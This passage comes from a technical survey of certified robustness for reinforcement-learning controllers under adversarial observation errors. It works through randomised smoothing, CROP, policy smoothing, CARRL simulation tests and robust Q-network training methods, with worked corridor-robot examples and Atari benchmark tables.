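For the strongest adversary, ν(*s*) is the observation in *B*(*s*) that minimizes the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeating this calculation from any initial guess converges to the controller's worst-case value.

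For a Q-network, the minimum is over the actions the network would choose under some permitted observation. At 1.18 metres, the adversary can make the robot advance, which is worth −0.25, or wait, which is worth 0.95 times the value of the same state, so the value is −0.25. At 1.48 metres, the robot always advances, and the value is 0.95 × −0.25, or about −0.24. This calculation finds the loss that the Q-value bound missed, but it requires the transition probabilities and a value for every state.

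Choosing the best controller is harder than evaluating a given one, because the controller with the best guarantee in one state may not have the best guarantee in another. Suppose the corridor is either clear or blocked, the adversary can make either look like the other, and the robot makes a single decision. Advancing earns 1 in a clear corridor and −0.25 in a blocked one, and waiting earns 0. The robot can guarantee a reward of 1 in a clear corridor only by advancing whatever it observes, but it then earns −0.25 if the corridor is blocked. To rule out that loss, it must always wait, which also earns 0 when the corridor is clear.

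In the corridor, no controller that acts on the current observation is best in both states. Zhang and colleagues proved with a three-state example that an optimal policy, one at least as good as every other in every state, need not exist. They also showed that random choices can achieve combinations of values that no deterministic controller matches. A robot that ignores its sensor and tosses a coin to decide whether to advance earns 0.5 on average when the corridor is clear and −0.125 when it is blocked. Every deterministic rule does worse in at least one case. A designer who knows how often each case occurs can still maximise the average reward, by making the robot always advance if the corridor is clear more than 20 per cent of the time.

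### A bound on lost reward that is empty for most Q-networks

Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much reward the strongest adversary can take away:

$$\max_s\left\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

*D*_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In α, max|*R*| is the largest absolute reward possible in a single step.

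A deterministic Q-network puts all its probability on one action, so the distance is either 0 or 1. If it is 0 everywhere, no permitted error changes an action and no reward is lost, which action certificates would already prove. If any permitted error can change the action in even one state, the bound equals α. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 762, but total discounted reward lies between −20 and 20, so no adversary could take away more than 40. Any Q-network with a switching point has states near it where even an arbitrarily small error changes the action, so the bound is valid but uninformative for these networks.

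The theorem is more informative about controllers whose action probabilities change gradually with the observation, and Zhang and colleagues used it to justify a training penalty that encourages such gradual change. A designer can also make an existing network's action probabilities change gradually by adding random noise to its observations.

### Randomised smoothing

Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres away and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 metres to its reading before passing it to the network. It advances if the noisy reading exceeds 1.25 metres, which happens with probability Φ(0.75), or 77 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an adversary first lowers the reading by 0.1 metres, the probability falls to Φ(0.25), or 60 per cent. Without the added noise, lowering the reading by 0.15 metres would reduce the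 probability of advancing from 1 to 0.

Randomised smoothing turns this into a guarantee for any network. Suppose that all one knows about a network is that it advances with probability *p* under the noise. An adversary then moves the centre of the noise by a distance of at most *B*. The network that loses most is one that advances only on the noisy readings that become relatively rarest after the move. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies these readings. For Gaussian noise they fill everything on one side of a straight boundary, and the probability of advancing is still at least

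$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

The corridor robot advances only on one side of a boundary, which makes it a worst case, so the formula gives its probability of 60 per cent exactly. For other networks, the true probability can be higher than the formula's value.

One estimates *p* by running the network on many noise samples and subtracting an allowance for sampling error. The method does not require analysing the network's weights, so it works for large networks and image inputs. Cohen and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2019.

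### Smoothed Q-values

*CROP* uses smoothing to certify individual actions. For each observation, its controller averages the Q-values over many noise samples and takes the action with the highest average. If *a*₁ has the highest average $\tilde Q$, *a*₂ has the second highest, and all values lie between *V*_min and *V*_max, no error with an ℓ2 size below *r* can change the action:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

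The method estimates the range from sample runs and clips any values outside it, so a poor estimate cannot invalidate the certificate.

At 1.4 metres, with σ = 0.2 and values clipped to between 0 and 1, the average is 0.72 for advancing and 0.5 for waiting, and *r* is 0.060 metres. The averaged controller switches at 1.25 metres, so its true radius is 0.15 metres. The formula gives a smaller radius because it uses only the two averages and so allows for a rise in the value of waiting, which is actually constant. Allowing for sampling error, with the 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence used in *CROP*, reduces *r* to 0.053 metres. Each decision also takes 10,000 evaluations of the network.

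More noise makes the averaged values change more slowly but also brings them closer together, so the best σ depends on the task. *CROP* compared nine ways of training Q-networks on two Atari games, Freeway and Pong, and on pole balancing and simulated motorway driving. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, three of the networks still played Freeway as well as before at σ = 4, while in Pong a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the networks. The certified radius in Pong was high as the ball approached the agent's paddle. It was low just after the ball set off towards the opponent, when the agent had no critical move to make, so many of the decisions without a useful certificate mattered little.

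### Smoothing a whole run

Certifying every action is a demanding way to certify total reward, because a single uncertified step leaves the rest of the run open. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total directly and let individual actions change. Their controller adds one sample of Gaussian noise to each new observation, so a decision still takes one evaluation of the network. The adversary has a budget *B* for the whole episode:

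$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le B$$

where δₜ is the error it adds at step *t*. It may spend the budget unevenly, for instance by attacking a Pong agent only when the ball is near the paddle.

The argument for a single observation does not carry over directly, because the robot's first action partly reveals the noise in its first reading and the adversary can use this to choose the second error. The noisy readings under attack therefore no longer form one Gaussian distribution around a shifted centre. Kumar and colleagues solved this with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

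Random choices do not help the adversary, since some fixed outcome of those choices must do at least as much damage as the average. The proof then works backwards from the end of the run. Once everything before the last two errors is fixed, those errors amount to an ordinary shift of a Gaussian, and the worst-case probability depends only on the length of the shift. A single error of the same combined length at the earlier step therefore gives the same worst case. Repeating this replacement moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the adversary has not yet seen any noise. The formula for a single observation then applies, with *p* as the probability that a smoothed run without an adversary reaches a given reward threshold.

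If the robot reaches its goal in 95 per cent of smoothed runs and *B* equals σ, it still reaches it in at least 74 per cent of runs under any such attack. If *B* is twice σ, the guarantee drops to 36 per cent. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which the success rate falls exactly to this bound, so a higher guarantee would require some knowledge of the task or the controller. For rewards with many possible values, they estimate the distribution of total reward, apply the formula at every threshold and add up the results to bound the average.

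Kumar and colleagues tested Q-networks on pole balancing, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, and a continuous-output controller on Mountain Car, in which a car must climb a hill. They trained all the smoothed agents with noise and computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. In pole balancing and one-point Pong, the certified average reward of the smoothed agents, which holds against every attack within the budget, was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under one practical attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose for these games or because the attack was weak. They also found that the certificates did not extend well to a full game of Pong.

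### Budgets per step and per episode

An ℓ2 error of ε at each of *H* steps gives a total ℓ2 error of ε√*H* over the episode. A total budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps therefore allows only about 0.014 per step, while an error of 0.2 at every step requires a total budget of 2.83. A certificate for a total error of 0.2 is thus not directly comparable with one for an error of 0.2 at every step. The last column of the table applies Kumar and colleagues' formula to a robot that succeeds in 95 per cent of smoothed runs with σ = 0.2.

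| Steps | Error per step from a total of 0.2 | Total for an error of 0.2 per step | Certified success with an error of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 93% |
| 200 | 0.014 | 2.83 | 83% |
| 999 | 0.0063 | 6.32 | 53% |

The total error also grows with the number of inputs. If each of *d* channels can be wrong by ε, the total is ε√(*dH*). A Pong frame in these experiments has 84 × 84 pixels, so an error of one brightness level out of 255 in every pixel adds up to 3.3 over a 100-step round.

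*CROP* uses the same conversion to certify whole runs against an error of ε at each step. Its first bound subtracts a multiple of ε√*H*/σ from the average reward of the smoothed runs. If success earns 1 and failure 0, this bound is 0.39 for the 200-step row of the table, compared with 0.83 from Kumar and colleagues' formula. *CROP* describes its first bound as too loose for practical use.

Its second bound covers a percentile of total reward, usually the median. In the same example, the certified median is 1, which guarantees success in at least half of the runs. The number of runs limits how large an error this bound can cover. With 10,000 runs of 500 steps at 95 per cent confidence, no median bound is possible for an ε above about 0.15σ.

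The proofs in *CROP* assume that the attacker does not react to the noise during a run. The percentile bound still holds without this assumption, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for an attacker who does react.

### Searching every run that errors could cause

*CROP* also includes a method closer to reachability analysis. From one starting state, it uses smoothed Q-values to list every action that an error of ε could trigger, tries each in the environment, and repeats this from each resulting state. The lowest total reward in this tree is a lower bound on the total reward from that starting state. The method requires a deterministic environment that can return to earlier states, but not equations for the dynamics.

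The tree can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *CROP* searched 200 steps in the Atari games and only ten in pole balancing and driving, where almost every step earns a reward. For the most robust networks, the certified reward equalled the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of ε, so the bound was exact in those cases. In Pong, the method certified a reward above zero only for small errors and little noise.

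A sampling error can occur at each state in the tree. At 95 per cent confidence per state, the confidence in the final bound is 0.95ᴺ if errors could affect *N* of the states. That is 60 per cent for ten states and 0.6 per cent for 100. Keeping 95 per cent confidence overall for 200 states would only require increasing the allowance for sampling error in each Q-value from 1.2 to 2.0 per cent of the value range.

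### Other norms and risk-sensitive reward

ReCePS (Mu et al., 2024) replaces the threshold calculation with an optimisation over probability distributions (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). It finds the lowest average reward over all distributions of runs within a set divergence (a measure of difference) of the smoothed runs without an attack. These include every distribution an adversary could cause and many it could not, so the bound is sound but can be loose. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but it is equivalent to a problem with only two unknowns, which an ordinary solver can handle using sampled rewards. Different divergences suit errors measured in the ℓ2, ℓ1 or ℓ0 norm, where ℓ0 counts the altered inputs.

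Li and colleagues extended the method to a measure of performance that penalises variable results. If *G* is the total reward of a run, they bound

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[G],\qquad\beta<0$$

where the approximation holds for small β. For the earlier robot that collides in five runs out of 100 and still averages 0.94, the risk-sensitive value is 0.91 for β = −0.6, one of the settings they tested, and 0.34 for β = −5. Bad runs count for more, but good runs can still compensate for them.

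To measure the divergence, Li and colleagues assume that the adversary alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof supports this assumption for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the only ones in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues claim that their theory also covers other norms, but the assumption can fail for those. For example, with one channel and an ℓ4 budget of 0.2, an adversary can cause a shift of 0.2 in ℓ2 norm if it uses the whole budget in one step, but 0.75 if it spreads the budget over 200 steps.

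The guarantee also depends on the choice of divergence. For ℓ1 errors, Li and colleagues use total variation distance, which is at most 2Φ(*B*/2σ) − 1. When *B* equals σ, a 95 per cent success rate gives a guarantee of 57 per cent with this bound and 74 per cent with Kumar and colleagues' formula. That formula also covers ℓ1 errors, because the ℓ2 size of an error is never larger than its ℓ1 size.

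Li and colleagues trained Q-network controllers with different degrees of risk aversion for a simulated lunar lander, pole balancing and a machine maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion usually raised the certified bounds, even for ordinary average reward, but too much lowered them. The maintenance problem suggests why. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine has failed, so a risk-averse controller repairs earlier. Misreading the wear is then less likely to change its decision, but a very cautious controller spends too much on repairs.

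The lunar lander experiments used a σ of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. Kumar and colleagues' formula reduces a 99.9 per cent success rate to a guarantee of 18 per cent even at a budget of 0.2. The certified values at the larger budgets therefore probably reflect each controller's worst runs more than its usual performance.

| Method | Errors covered | Sampling | Confidence | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
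| *CROP*, single actions | ℓ2, per step | 10,000 noise samples per state | 95% per state | Freeway, Pong, pole balancing, driving |
| *CROP*, whole runs | ℓ2, per step, from an attacker who does not react | 10,000 runs | 95% | The same |
| *CROP*, search | ℓ2, per step | 10,000 noise samples per state | 95% per state | The same |
| Kumar and colleagues | ℓ2, whole episode | 10,000 runs | 95% | Pole balancing, Pong, Freeway, Mountain Car |
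| Li and colleagues | ℓ1 or ℓ2, whole episode | Number of runs not stated | 99% | Lunar lander, pole balancing, maintenance |

### Collisions under a reward guarantee

All of these guarantees apply to the smoothed controller, and smoothing can itself cause accidents. The forward analysis proved that the ordinary Q-network robot never comes within 0.85 metres of the obstacle. The proof relied on the robot always waiting at 1.1 metres, where no permitted reading exceeds 1.2. If the robot adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to each reading, it has a 23 per cent chance of advancing from there at each step, even with a perfect sensor. Within ten steps, it is about 92 per cent likely to have moved to 0.8 metres or closer. The averaged controller in *CROP* would still wait at 1.1 metres, because averaging removes most of the randomness from its choice.

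A high average reward does not rule out collisions, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem can also limit the probability of a collision. If that probability is at most *p* without an adversary, it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *B*/σ) under attack. Suppose 10,000 smoothed runs without an adversary produce no collision. At 95 per cent confidence, the collision probability is then below 0.03 per cent. The limit rises to 0.75 per cent under an attack with *B* equal to σ, and to 7.6 per cent with *B* twice σ. Certifying fewer than one collision in 10,000 attacked runs with *B* equal to σ would require about 2.5 million collision-free runs without an adversary, and no finite number of runs can reduce the limit to zero.

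At one minute per run, the first test would take about a week on a real robot and the second nearly five years. Designers therefore usually rely on a simulator, and the stated confidence then applies to the simulator's dynamics and starting states but does not cover differences between the simulator and the real robot.

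## Simulation tests of bounds added to a trained Q-network

CARRL takes the action with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. Its proofs concern that estimate for a single decision and do not show how often a robot that follows the rule collides or reaches its goal. Everett and colleagues tested the rule's performance in three simulated tasks: avoiding a pedestrian, balancing a pole on a cart, and playing Atari Pong. They trained a Q-network for each task on correct observations, then added errors to the observations and varied the size of the error that CARRL assumed. With an assumed error of zero, CARRL is the ordinary Q-network, so the tests compare decision rules that use the same weights.

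| | Pedestrian | Cart-pole | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees either way | Push left or right | Six, four of which do nothing |
| Network | Two layers of 64 units | Two layers of 4 units | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| Observations with errors | The pedestrian's two coordinates | All four state variables | The ball's height |
| Lower bound | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lin | Exact |
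| Runs per setting | 100 trials across 5 random seeds | 200 random seeds | 50 games |

In the first two tasks, the errors came from uniform noise or from an attack called the fast gradient sign method with targeting (FGST). FGST finds the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. It then calculates which way each input must change for the network to favour that action, and moves every uncertain input that way by the full permitted error. When the corridor robot is at 1.2 metres, an attack of 0.1 metres raises the reading to 1.3. At that reading, the ordinary network wrongly advances, while CARRL waits.

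### Balancing a pole

The cart-pole controller earns a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200 steps. The ordinary network scored 200 with correct observations and 105 under an attack of 0.075 on every state variable. CARRL with an assumed error of 0.1 scored 200 under the same attack.

Random noise had to be much larger than the attack's error to do similar damage. Uniform noise of up to 0.5 reduced the ordinary network's score to 145. In radians, the usual unit for this task, 0.5 is about 29 degrees, more than twice the lean that ends a run. The attack did more harm with an error of about 4 degrees.

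Lütjens and colleagues earlier reported a fall from 199 to 141 under noise of only 0.25, and a recovery to 180 with an assumed error of 0.05. Their network had the same layout, so sensitivity to noise may vary a good deal even between networks of the same size.

### Avoiding a pedestrian

The pedestrian in the main tests walked straight towards its goal and did not try to avoid the robot. Attacks moved its observed position by up to 0.23 metres in each coordinate, and noise moved it by up to 0.5 metres. Both made the ordinary network collide much more often. Collisions fell as the assumed error rose, and average reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1 metres. Reward dropped sharply beyond about 0.2 metres. In an example with an assumed error of 2.0 metres and a correctly observed pedestrian, the robot ran away and never reached its goal.

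A robot that runs away has no collisions, so it would look successful if judged by collisions alone. Running away does lower the average reward, but how much depends on the values the designers chose. With 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for running out of time, 90 successes and 10 collisions in 100 runs give the same average before discounting as 88 successes, 2 collisions and 10 timeouts. If the reward for a collision were −1 instead, the second record would be clearly better (0.86 against 0.80), and a larger assumed error might be the best choice.

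Everett and colleagues also tested pedestrians who try to hit the robot. Once a second, the pedestrian either headed for the robot's projected position or continued towards its own goal, and more hostile pedestrians headed for the robot more often. Although the robot observed positions correctly in this test, a larger assumed error still reduced collisions because it made the robot keep its distance. The gain in reward was smaller than with observation errors, but the best assumed error was above zero against every hostile pedestrian. CARRL's certificate does not cover this threat. The network learned its Q-values among pedestrians who never chased the robot, so even an exact lower bound on those values can be too high.

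A simpler defence would enlarge the pedestrian's radius to cover every possible position. In the two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, enlarging the radius gave lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds, so it was even more pessimistic. They compared only Q-values here, not collision rates.

### Why a large assumed error makes the robot too cautious

One cause is that the error set can include states unlike any in training. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.5 metres and their centres appear to be 2.5 metres apart. If the assumed error is 2.0 metres, the set includes positions where they already overlap. Training includes few or no such states because a collision ends the run, so the network's values for them may be badly wrong. Lütjens and colleagues add that even a perfect Q-function could make the robot stop or flee if every action might lead to a collision.

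Loose bounds also contribute, but comparison with the full linear program suggests that they matter little at small assumed errors. CARRL and the linear program almost always chose the same action when the assumed error was below 0.1, and they earned similar rewards. They diverged at larger values as the Fast-Lin bounds loosened. CARRL did slightly better than the linear program when the assumed error was too small and slightly worse when it was too large, because looser bounds have much the same effect as a larger assumed error.

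The Pong test uses exact minimum Q-values instead of loose lower bounds. The attacker finds the ball in each frame and moves it down by up to seven pixels, which leads the ordinary network to place its paddle too low. CARRL moves the observed ball up one pixel at a time, up to the assumed error, runs the network on each version of the frames, including the original, and takes each action's lowest Q-value. An assumed error of seven pixels requires only eight evaluations. As in the other tasks, the score difference peaked when the assumed error was about equal to the actual one and fell as the assumed error grew further. Since the minima were exact, this fall shows that the worst-case rule can be too cautious even without relaxation.

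This result does not show how Fast-Lin would perform on images. The defence also relied on strong prior knowledge that only the ball moves, and only downwards. An attacker who changed other pixels would put the true frame outside the error set.

### Computing time

Adding bounds raised the average time per decision on a desktop processor from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in the cart-pole task and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in the pedestrian task. The times with bounds rely on computing the bounds for all actions in parallel. Lütjens and colleagues' earlier version handled the 11 headings one at a time and took about 20 milliseconds.

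The standard deviation of the pedestrian decision times was 1.62 milliseconds, almost as large as the average, so some decisions must have taken considerably longer than average. A robot with a fixed deadline has to allow for the slowest decision, which can't be determined from the average.

### Choosing the assumed error

Under attack, the assumed error that earned the highest reward was close to the actual error in all three tasks. Under uniform noise, the best assumed error was below the noise bound and less closely related to the size of the noise. Everett and colleagues explain that the FGST attack always uses the full permitted error, whereas most random errors are smaller.

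Setting the assumed error below the noise bound breaks the assumption behind the certificate. If the assumed error is half the noise bound, the error set contains the pedestrian's true position only a quarter of the time, because both coordinates must be within range. In Lütjens and colleagues' cart-pole test, the assumed error was 0.05, which covers one fifth of uniform errors of up to 0.25. If the errors are independent, all four variables are covered, and the guarantee applies, in only about one step in 625. CARRL still raised the reward from 141 to 180, so it was useful as a rule of thumb in that test.

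The corridor shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose the noise is uniform up to 0.1 metres, and the robot is at 1.2 metres, where it should wait, as often as it is at 1.4 metres, where it should advance.

| Assumed error (metres) | Advances when the reading exceeds | Wrongly advances at 1.2 m | Wrongly waits at 1.4 m | Average loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 25% | 0% | 0.013 |
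| 0.05 | 1.30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0% | 25% | 0.038 |

The best setting is 0.05, but its error set contains the true distance for only half of the readings. For example, a robot at 1.22 metres that reads 1.32 would advance with a supposedly guaranteed value of 0.54, although the network's value for that advance is only 0.44.

A designer can avoid this conflict by using two values for the assumed error. The limit on loss holds for any action, however the controller chose it, so the controller can choose an action with an assumed error of 0.05 and then compute the certificate with the full 0.1. At a reading of 1.32, advancing is worth at least 0.44 and waiting is worth 0.5, so advancing loses at most 0.06. Using the second value requires one more calculation of the bounds.

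Both settings require some knowledge of the actual error. Everett and colleagues found the best values by testing with known noise and attacks. They leave open how to tune the assumed error during operation without losing the guarantee.

### What a one-step gradient attack can show

A stronger attack might succeed where FGST fails, so CARRL's rewards under FGST are optimistic estimates of its rewards under the strongest attack of the same size.

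FGST can miss an effective error even in the corridor. Suppose the robot is 0.95 metres from the obstacle and the attacker may change the reading by up to 0.4. A reading of 1.35 would make the ordinary network advance, but the hidden unit is inactive at 0.95 metres, so the gradient is zero and FGST leaves the reading unchanged. FGST also looks only one step ahead, and it targets the ordinary network's rule, whereas an attacker who knew about CARRL would try to change the order of CARRL's lower bounds. In the pedestrian task only two inputs are uncertain, so trying 10,000 readings on a grid at each step would come close to finding the most damaging reading for that step.

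*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is a stronger alternative that takes many small gradient steps and keeps the result within the permitted error. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports results on the Atari game RoadRunner for a network trained with RADIAL, a method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) that uses bounds on the network's outputs. With errors of up to 5 brightness levels out of 255, the network scored 24,425 under a one-step attack and 7,195 under 30 steps of PGD. The gap may be narrower for CARRL's pedestrian and cart-pole networks, which are much smaller and have few uncertain inputs.

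Attacks can also be adapted to a particular defence. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) uses PGD and another attack, both adapted to smoothed Q-networks. The adapted PGD attack reduced one smoothed network's average Pong score from 20.6 to 1.6 at the largest error tested. A comparable attack on CARRL would follow the gradient of the lower bounds, which is easy to compute because Fast-Lin consists mostly of matrix products.

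### Later comparisons

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent rerun of the pedestrian tests or an attack designed for CARRL's lower bounds. Other researchers have compared CARRL with other methods on different tasks, with mixed results.

*CROP* tested a smoothed version of CARRL on pole balancing and simulated motorway driving, using the assumed errors that gave the best performance under noise and attacks. In pole balancing, CARRL's advantage appeared as the noise increased, although RADIAL sometimes had higher bounds on total reward. In driving, CARRL did well with little noise, but RADIAL did better with more. At high noise levels in driving, both controllers received noticeably more reward under a ten-step PGD attack than their certificates guaranteed, so either the attack was too weak or the certificates were loose.

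*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares CARRL with RADIAL and other defences on four driving tasks and four Atari games. CARRL earned less than RADIAL in all eight when there was no attack, and in seven of the eight under PGD. But it beat RADIAL in all four driving tasks under an attack labelled "worst-case policy". In one of them, CARRL's reward fell only from 8.0 to 7.5, while RADIAL's fell from 10.0 to 2.4. CARRL was still unreliable under this attack, since its average reward in another driving task fell from 24.4 to 4.9, with a standard deviation of 15.4.

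CARRL's PGD results are hard to interpret. In the driving task where it earned 8.0 without an attack, it earned 9.0 under PGD, and an attack that raises the reward is a weak test of the defence. The Atari results also need careful interpretation, since *CROP* describes CARRL as suitable only for tasks with few inputs. Bounds over thousands of uncertain pixels are likely to be very loose, which could explain why CARRL scored much lower than RADIAL even without an attack (13 against 21 in one game, and 18.5 against 33.2 in another).

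*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) reports the same CARRL averages and standard deviations for all eight tasks, so it probably reuses those results rather than testing CARRL again. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also chooses actions pessimistically, but its Pong and Freeway baselines are three other Q-networks, not CARRL.

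## Training experiments that make controllers easier to certify

CARRL uses a network that has already been trained. If the bounds are loose or two actions have nearly equal values, it chooses actions conservatively and few action certificates exist. Other researchers instead change the training so that the network is easier to certify.

### Why ordinary Q-networks certify poorly

Two actions often have nearly the same value because the controller can correct a poor choice at the next step. Waiting one step in a clear corridor only delays the reward, which reduces its value by 5 per cent if γ is 0.95 and by 1 per cent if γ is 0.99. To certify the better action when γ is 0.99, a verifier must bound the difference between the two Q-values to within 1 per cent of their size over the whole error set.

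Image inputs make that difficult. Suppose a hidden unit gives the same weight to each of the 84 × 84 pixels in an Atari frame. An error of one brightness level in every pixel can shift the unit's weighted sum by as much as turning about 28 pixels from black to white. Shifts like this leave many units undecided, and each undecided unit loosens the bounds on later layers.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues could not certify any of an ordinary Q-network's actions against errors of one brightness level out of 255 in the four Atari games they tried. Much of this failure came from the network's vulnerability to such errors. A PGD attack of the same size cut its Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, so the errors were changing important actions, which no tighter bound could have certified. But a second network, trained against PGD, still scored 21 under attack, and none of its actions could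 be certified either. Loose bounds were probably the main obstacle for that network.

### Penalties on a narrow lead

SA-DQN, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever another action comes too close to the network's preferred one:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

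Here θ is the weights, *a*\*(*s*) is the action that the network prefers in the true state *s*, and *c* is a small positive margin. Suppose the corridor robot is at 1.4 metres and ε = 0.1. Advancing has its smallest lead over waiting at a reading of 1.3, where the network values advancing at 0.6 and waiting at 0.5, so the inner maximum is −0.1. With *c* = 0.2, training pushes the network to widen the lead until it is at least 0.2 throughout the error set.

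Training can estimate the inner maximum with PGD or linear relaxation. PGD searches for a damaging observation but may miss the worst one, so it gives a lower bound. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound. Training can reduce that upper bound by widening the true lead or by finding weights that make the relaxation tighter, and both changes make the network easier to certify.

RADIAL uses interval bounds to reduce the overlap between the preferred action's possible values and those of the other actions. In the notation used for CARRL, the overlap with action *a* is max(0, *Q_u*(*a*) − *Q_l*(*a*\*)). At 1.4 metres with ε = 0.2, advancing can be worth as little as 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.5, so the overlap is 0.1. WocaR-DQN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, also estimates the worst value that could follow an action under attack and combines it with the usual training target.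 This estimate can include losses from later errors, which a bound on the current Q-value leaves out.

### The largest error instead of the average

A Q-network learns by reducing its Bellman error, the gap between its estimate Q(*s*, *a*) and the target *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′). The target combines the reward received with the network's estimate for the next state. Ordinary training reduces the average gap over the states visited. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that a small average gap is not enough.

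Suppose a network picks the right action everywhere in the corridor except in strips one millimetre wide, spaced 20 centimetres apart. It is wrong at only 0.5 per cent of distances, so it performs well in ordinary tests. But every distance is within 0.1 metres of a bad strip, so an attacker who can shift the distance reading by that much can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues proved that, for some decision processes, a function with this weakness exists however small the average error is.

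A limit on the largest error rules this out. If every estimate in the corridor is within δ of the true value, the network can choose wrongly only within δ metres of the switching point at 1.25, because the difference between the two values changes by 2 per metre. An attacker can cause a mistake only within ε + δ metres of that point.

The training method based on this argument, CAR-DQN, therefore targets the largest Bellman error. With *y*(*s*, *a*) for the expected target and *d*(*s*, *a*) for how often the controller visits a state and takes an action there, the objective is

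$$\sup_{s,a}\;d(s,a)\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big|\,y(s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a)\big|$$

Training works on small batches of examples. If *eᵢ* is the worst error for example *i* over its error set, CAR-DQN minimises

$$\sum_i\alpha_i e_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{e_j/\lambda}}$$

With λ = 1, an example with an error of 1.2 gets 73 per cent of the weight and one with an error of 0.2 gets 27 per cent. As λ approaches zero, all the weight shifts to the worst example, and as λ grows, the weights approach equality.

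Li and colleagues trained separate networks with the average, root-mean-square and largest error. On the game RoadRunner, the network trained with the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230. They credit the choice of norm, but most of the gain seems to come from training on the worst observation in each error set. CAR-DQN with equal weights averages over examples but still takes the worst observation for each one, and it scored 40,890 without an attack and 36,760 under PGD, with 94 per cent of its actions certified. Using only the worst example in each batch gave a score of 25,160, with less than 1 per cent of actions certified.

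### Results on Atari

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, compared these methods at several attack sizes. All the methods except CAR-DQN date from 2022 or earlier. The results for errors of 1/255 repeat those of their 2024 paper. The PGD attack took ten steps. MinBest is another attack that makes the network less likely to choose its preferred action. Each reward is an average over 50 episodes. The networks were trained with errors of up to 1/255, so the 5/255 columns test them on larger errors than they saw in training.

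| Game and training | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | MinBest, 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeway** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 33.6 | 23.4 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 25.0% |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 100% |
| RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 31.2 | 99.8% |
| WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 99.2% |
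| CAR-DQN with relaxation | 33.2 | 33.2 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 98.1% |
| **BankHeist** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 1,317 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 1,249 | 966 | 1 | 5 | 0% |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,030 | 1,051 | 99.1% |
| RADIAL | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,093 | 733 | 98.2% |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,094 | 1,041 | 98.7% |
| CAR-DQN with relaxation | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,191 | 1,234 | 97.4% |
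| **RoadRunner** | | | | | |
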